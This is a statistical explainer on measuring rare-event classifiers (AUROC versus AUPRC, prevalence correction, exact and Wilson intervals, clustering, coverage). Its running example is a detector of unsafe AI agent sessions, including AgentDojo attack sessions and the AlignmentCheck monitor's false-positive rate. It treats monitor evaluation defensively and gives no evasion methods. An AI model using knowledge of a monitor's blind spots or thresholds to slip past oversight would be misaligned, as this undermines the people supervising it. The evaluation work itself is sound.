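The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Researchers usually estimate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by average precision. To calculate it, they rank the cases from highest score to lowest, compute the PPV of the cases down to and including each positive, and take the mean of these values.

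Suppose a detector ranks ten sessions and the three unsafe ones come first, fourth and tenth. The first ranks above all seven safe sessions, the fourth above five of them and the tenth above none. The detector therefore orders 12 of the 21 unsafe-safe pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.57. The PPVs at the three unsafe sessions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, so average precision is 0.60.

Random scores give an average precision close to the prevalence, so the same average precision can be poor on one data set and excellent on another. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) predicts complications of very different frequency and therefore also reports average precision divided by prevalence.

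Software also matters more for precision-recall curves. Baygin and colleagues found that two ways of calculating the area under the curve nearly agreed (0.354 and 0.353) when scores were continuous, but that joining the points with straight lines overstated the area when scores were coarse. PPV is undefined at a threshold where the classifier flags nothing, and they found that one software option determined whether the program reported it as 0, 1 or not a number.

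AUROC does not depend on prevalence, provided scores within each class stay the same. Average precision does, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate for a simple model. Suppose the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.95. If the threshold is set to flag half the positives, the FPR is 1%:

| Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision | PPV when half the positives are flagged |
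|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 85% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.13 | 4.8% |

An AUROC of 0.95 is thus much less impressive for a rare event than it sounds. In this model, a detector with that AUROC that flags 90% of the positives would also flag 15% of the negatives. A detector that flags 90% of the positives and only 1% of the negatives, like the one in the example, would have an AUROC of about 0.995.

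AUROC is also the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1. A company with 100,000 sessions and a few analysts can use only the part of the curve below an FPR of about 1%, which contributes at most 0.01 to the area. It can instead report the sensitivity at an FPR that produces no more flags than its analysts can review. In the normal model, sensitivity is 50% at an FPR of 1% and 22% at 0.1%. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe a similar measure, specificity at a fixed sensitivity, and advise choosing the threshold on different data from those used to report the result. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) sets a limit on the share of flags that are false and maximizes sensitivity within it, which suits a team with a firm target for PPV.

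Van Calster and colleagues object to a related measure, the partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve above some minimum sensitivity or specificity. They write that requiring at least 90% sensitivity, though it sounds sensible, can imply very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence, so it has no basis in the consequences of decisions. This is a good argument against arbitrary limits, but a limit on the FPR can have a practical basis. When an event is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so limiting the FPR is close to limiting the number of sessions people have to read, which is determined by staffing.

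### The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC

Many researchers conclude that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots of imbalanced data can be deceptive because readers misinterpret specificity. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance because many false positives can still amount to a low FPR, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for a similar claim.

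Maier-Hein and colleagues illustrate the point with a simulation of a rare class in which AUROC is 0.95 and average precision is 0.32. They consider average precision more intuitive here because it reflects the low PPV. They also list its drawbacks, such as being harder to interpret and having no fixed value for a random classifier. They recommend reporting both measures if the choice between them isn't clear.

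Others deny that AUROC is misleading. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, use a simulation and a case study from biology to argue that critics have misinterpreted the difference between the two curves. Van Calster and colleagues write that AUROC measures how well scores separate the classes and was never meant to include the costs of errors. They recommend reporting it with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness, and they advise against AUPRC because it ignores true negatives and mixes separation with prevalence. Five of them, including Van Calster, had helped write *Metrics Reloaded*.

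Neither area measures calibration. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian tumour model by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, although the probabilities would then be too low to justify advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

The most detailed rebuttal is by McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Their first theorem writes the two areas in the same form. Take the score of each positive in turn as the threshold t, and average over the positives:

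AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

The second line follows from Bayes' rule, because (1 − π) × FPR / flag rate is the share of flags that are false, or 1 − PPV. Apart from the constant 1 − π, the second line differs from the first only in dividing the false-positive rate by the flag rate. The false-positive rate therefore gets a weight of 100 at a threshold that flags 1% of cases, and a weight of 2 at one that flags half of them.

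They define a mistake as a positive ranked immediately below a negative, and correct it by swapping the two. Their second theorem shows that every such swap raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when it is nearer the top of the ranking. In the example of ten sessions, moving the unsafe session in fourth place up to third raises average precision by 0.056, while moving the one in tenth place up to ninth raises it by only 0.011. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.048.

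The paper concludes that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. It recommends AUROC when nobody knows yet how people will use the model. It also recommends AUROC when misses are very harmful, because users will then set a low threshold and the mistakes that matter will be far down the ranking. It recommends AUPRC when false positives are the main concern, for example in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

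A third theorem concerns fairness between two groups, one with far fewer positives than the other. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated for the group with fewer positives. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the mistake whose correction would raise AUPRC most lies entirely within the other group with probability approaching 1. Developers who choose models by AUPRC may therefore improve them mostly for the group with more positives.

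McDermott and colleagues tested this first on synthetic data, with prevalences of 5% and 1% in the two groups and an initial AUROC of about 0.85. They repeatedly corrected whichever mistake most improved the chosen measure. Both groups improved about equally when that measure was AUROC, but the group with more positives improved much more when it was AUPRC. In a second version, they chose among random reshufflings of the scores, and choosing by AUPRC worsened the ranking for the group with fewer positives. That version had only 100 cases per group, so the group with 1% prevalence had about one positive, and the size of the effect may not carry over to real data sets.

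They then trained models on four real data sets, each divided once by sex and once by race. Results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalences. Where prevalences differed more, higher AUPRC came with a larger advantage for the group with more positives. They call this effect mild, but it grew with the difference in prevalence across the eight comparisons (rank correlation 0.905). The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but there is still limited evidence that the effect it describes causes much harm in practice.

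The study also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that did not make the claim.

Part of the disagreement comes from two different uses of the numbers. The example with 0.95 and 0.32 is about whether a reader will overestimate a single classifier. McDermott and colleagues are concerned with comparing classifiers, for which a score's value matters less than whether it rises for the right improvements. They are right that rarity alone does not settle that comparison. Still, their advice to use AUROC when misses are especially harmful assumes that the user can review all the cases flagged at a low threshold. A company that can review only 1,000 of 100,000 sessions cannot do this, however harmful a miss would be, and AUROC counts improvements among sessions that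 nobody will open as much as any others. For such a company, sensitivity at an FPR within its review capacity is a better basis for choosing a detector than the area under either curve.

### Average precision at a reference prevalence

Average precision is also hard to compare across places or periods. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) describes a fraud detector whose AUPRC fell over time while fraud became rarer. Its operators could not tell from the AUPRC alone whether the detector had become worse or there was just less fraud to find.

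Their solution is to calculate PPV as if the test set had a chosen reference prevalence, π₀. They call this calibration, although it has nothing to do with whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Each false positive gets a weight:

PPV at π₀ = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

Suppose a test set of 100,000 sessions has a prevalence of 1%, and the detector finds 900 unsafe sessions with 990 false alarms. The detector's PPV is then 47.6%. For a reference prevalence of 0.1%, w is about 10.1, so the 990 false alarms count as 9,990 and PPV falls to 8.3%, as in the earlier table. Repeating this correction at every threshold gives average precision at the reference prevalence. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) uses a similar correction to compare precision-recall curves from two intensive-care data sets.

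Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit card data in which 0.17% of payments were fraudulent. They compared it with dropping negatives at random from the test set until it had the reference prevalence, measuring AUPRC, and averaging over 1,000 repetitions. The two methods gave very close results. In synthetic data, ordinary AUPRC fell sharply as prevalence went from 50% to 0.1%, while the corrected version hardly changed. But the researchers had kept the scores within each class the same, so this confirms the algebra and does not show how well the method works when the cases change.

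The reference prevalence can also affect which model ranks first. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of 614 data sets, most of them fairly balanced. The rankings were largely similar across the whole collection, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 for even the least similar pair of measures. But on the four data sets with a prevalence below 1%, the measures often ranked different models first. AUPRC recalculated at 50% prevalence ranked models on these four more like AUROC than like ordinary AUPRC, because the recalculation had removed most of the weight on false positives. Four data sets are too few to show how often this happens, but the reason for it is not specific to them.

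The paper therefore advises choosing a reference prevalence close to the one expected in use, or the lowest plausible one to prepare for the worst case. If the company thinks that between 0.01% and 0.1% of its sessions are unsafe, it should expect its detector's PPV to be between 0.9% and 8.3%, and plan its review team for the lower figure.

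## Test sets with an artificial class mix or few positives

If 0.1% of sessions are unsafe, a company has to label about 100,000 random sessions to collect 100 unsafe ones. Researchers therefore often choose the class mix of a test set themselves, by undersampling the negatives or adding positives from another source, such as staged attacks. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) lists deleting cases among the usual ways to set the share of faults in a benchmark.

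### Measures that change with the mix

The table sets the earlier test on 100 unsafe and 100 safe sessions (90 true positives, one false positive) beside the full 100,000 sessions:

| | 100 unsafe, 100 safe | 100 unsafe, 99,900 safe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 98.99% |
| PPV | 98.9% | 8.3% |
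| NPV | 90.8% | 99.99% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |

Unlike AUPRC, AUROC also keeps its expected value when the class mix changes. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) notes that the ROC curve stays the same only "in the population limit". In a small test set, the curve and the rates can differ from their true values by chance.

A balanced test set can also rank detectors in the wrong order. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ranking of two classifiers by F1 or AUPRC can reverse when only the prevalence changes. Of detectors A and B from the earlier comparison, B has the slightly higher F1 on 100 unsafe and 100 safe sessions, at 0.947 against 0.942. At a prevalence of 0.1%, A's F1 is 0.15 and B's is 0.02.

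### Reweighting to the real prevalence

If the test set came from undersampling, the weight that Siblini and colleagues would give each false positive to restore the original prevalence is one over the sampling rate β:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP / β)

Here β is 100 / 99,900, so the one false alarm counts as 999 and PPV is again 8.3%. Also dividing the true negatives by β corrects accuracy and NPV. An enriched test set has no meaningful β, so the company can instead put the measured sensitivity and FPR into the PPV formula with the prevalence it expects. When nobody knows the real prevalence, Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting PPV over a range of prevalences on a logarithmic scale.

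Some researchers instead delete cases until the test set has the prevalence they want. This wastes data, especially when they delete positives. Abbasi and colleagues had 831 attacked and 825 other sessions in one test pool. Deleting attacked sessions to reach a 2% attack rate would have left only about 17 of them. An earlier version of their study did discard positives this way, and one detector's interval was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting. Matching the reweighted interval's width by collecting more data would take roughly six times as many cases.

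Deleting negatives also adds noise. Brabec and colleagues used an image classifier to find pictures of agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of a standard image collection. They estimated the precision-recall curve at 1% prevalence once by reweighting the full set and 30 times by deleting negatives at random. The 30 curves varied considerably, even though each came from 5,000 images. Siblini and colleagues had found that the two methods agreed closely, but they averaged over 1,000 random deletions. A team that deletes negatives only once gets just one of these varying curves.

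*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, advised making test sets resemble the real class mix as closely as possible, but warned against discarding minority cases to do so. The later advice, to keep every case and adjust the measures, is better for rare events. A team that already has an unsampled test set can still add positives to measure sensitivity, then reweight the result.

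### A study that balanced its records before splitting them

In *A Systematic Machine Learning Based Approach* (2018), Perveen, Shahbaz and colleagues predicted the risk of fatty-liver disease from 40,637 Canadian patient records. They sorted the records into four risk classes by blood level of triglycerides, a type of fat. Only 189 records (0.47%) were in the highest class.

The researchers trained a decision tree on 66% of the records and tested it on the other 34%. For a second tree they first balanced the data. They kept the 189 highest-risk records, drew about 250 from each of the other classes, and only then split the resulting 939 or so records into training and test sets. The highest class therefore made up about 20% of the second test set. The results for that class were:

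| | All records | Balanced records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.024 | 0.637 |
| FPR | 0.001 | 0.110 |
| AUROC | 0.507 | 0.809 |
| Reported PPV | 0.133 | 0.647 |
| PPV at a prevalence of 0.47% | 0.133 | about 0.026 |

The FPR rose from 0.1% to 11% after balancing. At the original prevalence, the second tree's PPV would therefore be about 2.6%, a fifth of the first tree's, even though its reported PPV is almost five times as high. The 2.6% is approximate because balancing also changed the proportions of the three lower classes, which the tree may misclassify at different rates, but the FPR would have to fall below 2% for the second tree to match the first. The second tree's published error rates also imply a PPV nearer 0.59 than the reported 0.647, but this discrepancy is small compared with the effect of prevalence.

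Perveen and colleagues concluded that balancing had not helped, because the average AUROC rose only from 0.731 to 0.746. That average weights each class by its size, so the highest-risk class hardly affected the figure of 0.731. The AUROC for that class alone rose from about chance to 0.809, which suggests that the second tree was much better at recognising these patients. The evidence is limited, because a test set of 34% of 189 records has only about 64. Testing both trees on the same 34% of the original records would have shown how much of each change came from the training and how much from the test set.

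### How much one false alarm can tell

Reweighting gives the right PPV on average, but it also magnifies random error. If the agent detector's true FPR is 1%, a test on 100 random safe sessions has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms, a 37% chance of producing one and an 18% chance of producing two. With 90 hits, the corrected PPV would be 100% with no false alarms, 8.3% with one and 4.3% with two.

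A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. For one false alarm in 100, its lower limit is the FPR at which the probability of one or more false alarms is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the FPR at which the probability of one or none is 2.5%. The interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At a sensitivity of 0.90 and a prevalence of 0.1%, those limits correspond to PPVs of 78% and 1.6%. The test result is therefore consistent with both a detector whose flags are mostly right and one that raises about 60 false alarms for each unsafe session it finds.

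Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the FPR, so more positives would not help much. With k false alarms, the standard error of the FPR is about 1/√k of its value. A team needs about 100 false alarms to bring the standard error down to 10% of the FPR, which takes 10,000 safe sessions if the FPR is 1% and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. Brabec and colleagues warn that even 10,000 negatives give a very noisy estimate at an FPR of 0.1%, since they yield only about ten false alarms.

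The same paper proves a bound on the resulting error in PPV. The bound uses two ratios, one for sensitivity and one for the FPR, each calculated by dividing the half-width of the interval by the estimate. If both ratios are below 1, the range of possible PPVs is no wider than the larger ratio at any prevalence. In one of the paper's examples, sensitivity is 0.6 ± 0.06 and the FPR is 0.001 ± 0.0005. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.5, so the range is at most 50 percentage points wide. The actual maximum is 31 points, at a prevalence of about 0.15%. An error of only 0.05 percentage points in the FPR can therefore determine whether a detector is usable.

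### The rule of three

When a test produces no false alarms at all, the team can still calculate an upper bound. If the true FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. With 100 clean negatives, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the FPR is below about 3%. A PPV of 50% at 0.1% prevalence required an FPR of about 0.0009, and supporting that figure takes about 3,300 safe sessions without a single false alarm. A PPV of 90% requires an FPR of about 0.0001, and thus about 30,000.

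The detector's FPR must be well below the target for it to pass such a test reliably. A detector with an FPR of exactly 0.0009 would raise no false alarms in 3,300 safe sessions only 5% of the time, and one with a third of that FPR would do so 37% of the time. If one false alarm occurs, the same confidence requires about 5,300 safe sessions.

Abbasi and colleagues report such a bound for a classifier that reads the full text of each session. It flagged none of the 825 negatives in their test pool, so its measured PPV was 100% at any prevalence. They give an upper bound of 0.004 for its FPR and a lower bound of 0.771 for its PPV at an attack rate of 2%. With the same FPR, its PPV could be as low as about 16% at a prevalence of 0.1%.

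### Few positives

Small numbers of positives cause the same difficulty for sensitivity. If a detector finds 18 of 20 unsafe sessions, the exact interval for its sensitivity runs from 68% to 99%, so it may miss almost a third of unsafe sessions or almost none.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) calculates how many positives a study needs. For a true sensitivity of 0.90, a 95% interval of ±10 percentage points requires about 40 positives, ±5 points requires about 145, and ±2.5 points about 560. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample would need about 145,000 sessions to include 145 unsafe ones, which is the main reason to enrich a test set with positives. But the added positives should resemble those that occur in use. If the company tests only on unsafe sessions that its present detector found, it will overestimate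 that detector's sensitivity, however many it collects.

Simulation can supply any number of positives. Wheat and colleagues tested 14 fault detectors on 40,000 simulated cases, partly because real production data contain too few faults to measure performance properly. This removes most of the sampling error, but real faults may not resemble the simulated ones.

### Wilson and exact intervals

The textbook interval for a proportion p is p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], which relies on a normal approximation. It works badly when p is near 0 or 1. The Wilson interval uses the same approximation but calculates the standard error from each possible true value instead of from the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

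[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Its midpoint is roughly the proportion the team would get after adding two successes and two failures to the data. For the results above, the three methods give:

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 hits in 20 positives | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 68% to 99% |
| 1 false alarm in 100 negatives | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
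| No false alarms in 100 negatives | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The exact limit of 3.6% in the last row is higher than the 3% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

Several simulation studies found the normal approximation unreliable for small samples. Anglin found that with fewer than 50 cases and a high true proportion, nominal 95% intervals often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes only about 60%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured 92.5% coverage even with 100 cases. They prefer the Wilson interval to the exact interval, which they consider wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses the Wilson interval as its default for yes-or-no results.

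Those recommendations suit sensitivity, but they are less convincing for a very low FPR. Anglin's simulations used true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95, and Bowyer and colleagues drew theirs evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector's true FPR is 0.17% and the company tests it on 100 safe sessions. There is a 16% chance of at least one false alarm, and any false alarm puts the lower end of the Wilson interval at 0.18% or higher. The interval therefore misses the true value 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The exact interval never misses more than 5% of the time if the cases are independent, so it is the more dependable choice for rare false alarms. The choice also affects PPV. After one false alarm in 100, the highest plausible PPV at 0.1% prevalence is 34% with the Wilson interval and 78% with the exact interval.

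### Many cases from one user or task

All these intervals assume independent cases. Sessions from one user or task tend to resemble each other, so a detector that wrongly flags one of them may well flag others. Anglin adjusts for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of B cases each, it is

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in correctness that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives an effective sample size, which replaces n in the interval.

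Suppose the company's 3,330 clean safe sessions came from 111 users with 30 sessions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.9, which reduces the effective sample size to about 850. The upper bound on the FPR rises from 0.09% to 0.35%, and the PPV that the test can support at 0.1% prevalence falls from 50% to about 20%. The company would have to assume a value for ρ, because a test with no errors provides no information about how errors cluster.

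Clustering can have a larger effect than this in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors in language-model tests were more than three times as large after allowing for related questions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compared Wilson intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of related trials with replacement and recalculates the result. The bootstrap intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for single models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled estimate.

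Abbasi and colleagues used this method for AgentDojo, resampling 117 groups of sessions, with the sessions in each group sharing a user task. AlignmentCheck, run on the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, flagged 3.8% of the 392 benign sessions. At an attack rate of 2%, this implies a PPV of 0.32, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.59.

Cluster bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow when there are few clusters. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals from a version of this bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Also resampling the texts within each person raised this to 94.7%, as did using an analytic interval adjusted for both the effective sample size and the number of people. If the test produced no false alarms, every resample will also contain none, so neither kind of bootstrap helps unless the analyst adds artificial errors, as Anglin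 does.

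## Coverage: how many cases the classifier answers

The measures so far assume that the classifier answers every case. Some classifiers give no answer when a case is unlike their training data or when the prediction is too uncertain. Coverage is the share of cases that a classifier answers. Toxicologists often report it because a model fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand chemicals may not work on others.

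### The applicability domain

*Development and application of consensus in silico models* (Collins, Mailloux and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the number of substances inside a model's applicability domain divided by the number tested. The applicability domain is the set of chemical structures similar enough to the training data for people to trust a prediction. A metal alloy, for example, lies outside the domain of a model fitted only to small organic molecules. Users mostly discard predictions for substances outside the domain.

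One way to define the domain is by distance. The software describes each substance as a list of numbers and measures how far it is from the nearest training substance. A substance is outside the domain if that distance exceeds a cut-off. Tieghi, Moreira-Filho and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Machine Learning Model and a Web Portal*, used this method for models that predict which chemicals cause skin allergies. Their cut-off depends on a parameter that they set to 0.5 and call arbitrary. Coverage also depends on how the software describes a substance. On one of their data sets, it was 83% when the numbers recorded structural fragments and 93% when they recorded calculated chemical properties, whichever learning algorithm they used.

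The other common method is a confidence cut-off, where the model answers only if its estimated probability is close enough to 0 or 1. This excludes cases that resemble training data from both classes, which a distance rule would accept. But a model can also wrongly assign a probability near 0 or 1 to a case unlike any in its training data, so the two methods are not interchangeable.

### Abstaining on uncertain cases

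Machine-learning researchers call a model that may abstain a selective classifier, or a classifier with a reject option. Chow (1957) looked for the best policy for machines that read printed characters, giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The same reasoning extends the earlier rule for choosing a threshold. Let c_R be the cost of having a person review a case, and c_FP and c_FN the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If p is the probability that the case is positive, review is cheaper than either answer when

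c_R / c_FN < p < 1 − c_R / c_FP

Suppose that a flag stops the agent automatically, and that a false alarm costs the company as much as 20 reviews and a miss as much as 2,000 reviews. The detector should stop sessions with a probability above 95%, ignore those below 0.05% and send the rest to an analyst. But if a flag only sends the session to an analyst, flagging is the same as abstaining, so c_FP equals c_R and no probability satisfies the condition.

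*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate reject thresholds for different classes.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how low the error rate on answered cases can go at a given coverage. A classifier can trivially avoid errors by rejecting every case, but they show that it can also do so with useful coverage if the true rule is one of a finite list of candidates and the labels contain no mistakes. The classifier answers only when all the candidates that fit the training data agree, and the share of cases it rejects shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training cases. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, they construct a distribution on which any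 classifier that guarantees zero errors must reject every case.

Researchers usually plot the error rate on answered cases against coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on this curve. A developer can fix the highest acceptable error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise the error rate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers often summarise the curve of accuracy against coverage by the area under it.

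For rare events, these curves have the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose the agent detector abstained on all 1,089 sessions that it now flags. It would answer "safe" for the other 98,911 and be wrong about 10 of them. Its error rate would fall from 1.01% to 0.01% at 98.9% coverage, which would look excellent on the plot. But the detector would never flag anything, and if nobody read the sessions it abstained on, it would catch no unsafe sessions.

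### What abstentions do to the other measures

Now suppose the detector abstains on 30 of the 100 unsafe sessions and 9,970 of the 99,900 safe ones. Its coverage is 90%. Among the sessions it answers, it flags 90% of the unsafe ones and 1% of the safe ones, as before. Because it answers only 70 of the unsafe sessions, it flags 63 of the 100, not the 90 that these percentages alone would suggest.

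The results depend on what happens to the abstentions:

| | Left out of the count | Treated as unflagged | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sessions caught | 63 of 70 | 63 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Specificity | 99.0% | 99.1% | 89.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Sessions to read | 962 | 962 | 10,962 |
| PPV | 6.5% | 6.5% | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that reviewers recognise every unsafe session they read. Even with that assumption, Detector B from the earlier comparison does better. It answers every session and finds 99 unsafe ones with 10,089 flags, so it catches more of them and gives the analysts less to read.

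Overall coverage reveals little about the unsafe sessions, because it is an average weighted by prevalence:

coverage = π × (share of positives answered) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives answered)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a detector could abstain on every unsafe session and still have a coverage of 99.9%. Studies should therefore report coverage for each class, here 70% for unsafe sessions and 90% for safe ones. They should also report sensitivity over all unsafe sessions, including those on which the detector abstains. If nobody reviews the abstentions, they count as misses, and overall sensitivity is the share of unsafe sessions answered (0.70) times the sensitivity among those (0.90), or 0.63. If people review the abstentions, studies should count them as flags and add them to the workload.

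### A skin-allergy model with common positives

Tieghi and colleagues report coverage beside the other measures, which makes their study a useful test of how to read them together. They trained models on results from human patch tests, with sensitisers (substances that can cause allergic contact dermatitis) as the positives. Across the 24 models in their main results, coverage ran from 83% to 94%. The model they chose for their web tool had:

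- coverage of 90.5%
- sensitivity of 0.83 and specificity of 0.92
- balanced accuracy of 0.88, which they call the correct classification rate
- PPV of 0.97 and NPV of 0.60.

The PPV is high partly because sensitisers are the majority. This model's data set has 132 sensitisers and 37 non-sensitisers, a prevalence of 78%. Prevalence in the other three data sets is between 79% and 82%. Calling every substance a sensitiser would therefore give a PPV of about 0.80. One of the weaker models has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, barely better than chance, and still has a PPV of 0.85.

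With the published sensitivity and specificity, the chosen model's predictive values at other prevalences would be:

| Prevalence of sensitisers | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| 78% (the study's data) | 97% | 60% |
| 50% | 91% | 84% |
| 10% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 9% | 99.8% |

Tieghi and colleagues write that the tool gives risk assessors confidence in its positive predictions, which is reasonable for a collection of chemicals like theirs. But if only one in ten of the chemicals an assessor screens is a sensitiser, nearly half the positive predictions would be wrong, and the negative ones would be more reliable. The rates behind this estimate are also probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the test sets.

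The researchers also tested the tool on 63 other substances, 42 of them sensitisers. The published sensitivity of 94% applies only to the 48 substances that were inside the applicability domain. The other published rates imply that about 32 of the 48 were sensitisers and that the tool identified about 30 of them, so its sensitivity across all 42 sensitisers was roughly 71%. The paper compares the 94% with 91% for an older tool, VEGA, from a separate evaluation. We can't tell which tool would find more sensitisers without knowing the coverage of both on the same substances.

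Another set of models in the study suggests that undersampling can reduce coverage. These models sorted substances into strong, weak and non-sensitisers, and the researchers randomly dropped some of the weak ones, the largest class, before training. Coverage was 49% with structural fragments and 81% with chemical properties, compared with about 91% for both in the corresponding two-class models. With fewer training substances, a new substance is often further from its nearest neighbour. But the study did not isolate this effect, and the two sets of models also used slightly different data.

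### Combining models to answer more cases

Different models have different domains, so combining them can raise coverage. Collins and colleagues at Health Canada tested this with 53 existing models for nine kinds of toxic effect. For each effect, they tried every combination of the available models with six voting methods, producing 70 to 6,088 candidates.

A combined model answers if the models whose domains include the substance hold at least half the total voting weight. If four models have weights of 0.80, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60, half the total is 1.40. When a substance is inside the domains of only the models weighted 0.75 and 0.60, their combined weight is 1.35, so the combined model doesn't answer. When it is inside the domains of only those weighted 0.80 and 0.65, the weight is 1.45 and the combined model answers. In a simple majority vote of two models, each has half the weight, so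 by this rule the pair answers whenever either model can.

The researchers did not measure predictive performance by balanced accuracy alone. They used 0.7 × balanced accuracy + 0.3 × sensitivity, which works out as 0.65 × sensitivity + 0.35 × specificity, because they wanted to miss few toxic substances. They then looked for candidates that no other candidate beat on both this score and coverage, a set known as the Pareto front. For two of the nine effects, the front included these models:

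| Effect | Model | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to the estrogen receptor | One commercial model | 64.4% | 0.922 |
| Binding to the estrogen receptor | The same model and a Health Canada model | 97.1% | 0.897 |
| Binding to the androgen receptor | One Health Canada model | 87.2% | 0.847 |
| Binding to the androgen receptor | The same model and a US consensus model | 98.6% | 0.833 |

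For estrogen-receptor binding, the pair answers for about 1,770 more of the 5,401 substances and scores 0.025 lower. That seems a good trade-off for a government that has to screen thousands of chemicals. The lower score doesn't show that the pair is worse on the substances both can answer, since the added ones may be harder. To find out, the researchers would have to score both on the same substances.

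Combining all the available models generally did worse than the best small combinations, and combinations on the Pareto front used an average of 41% of the available models. All the scores may be too high, because some of the original models had been trained on the same substances used for scoring and the researchers had no independent data for a final test.

Coverage also depends on which cases the classifier is given. On about 16,000 substances from Canada's national inventory, the best combinations for the androgen receptor covered 79% to 86%, compared with 95.5% to 98.6% on the data used to select them. A team that plans its workload from test-set coverage may therefore have many more unanswered cases than it expected once the classifier is in use.

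### Coverage of prediction sets

Statisticians also use "coverage" to mean how often a confidence interval contains the true value. Conformal prediction applies this idea to individual cases. It gives each session a set of labels, which can be "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. Coverage is the share of sessions whose set includes the true label.

To build these sets, developers take labelled cases held out from training and calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to each case's true label. For a target of 90%, they choose a cut-off with about 90% of these values at or below it. The set for a new case includes every label whose value, calculated the same way, is at or below the cut-off. If the new cases come from the same population, the sets include the true label at least 90% of the time on average.

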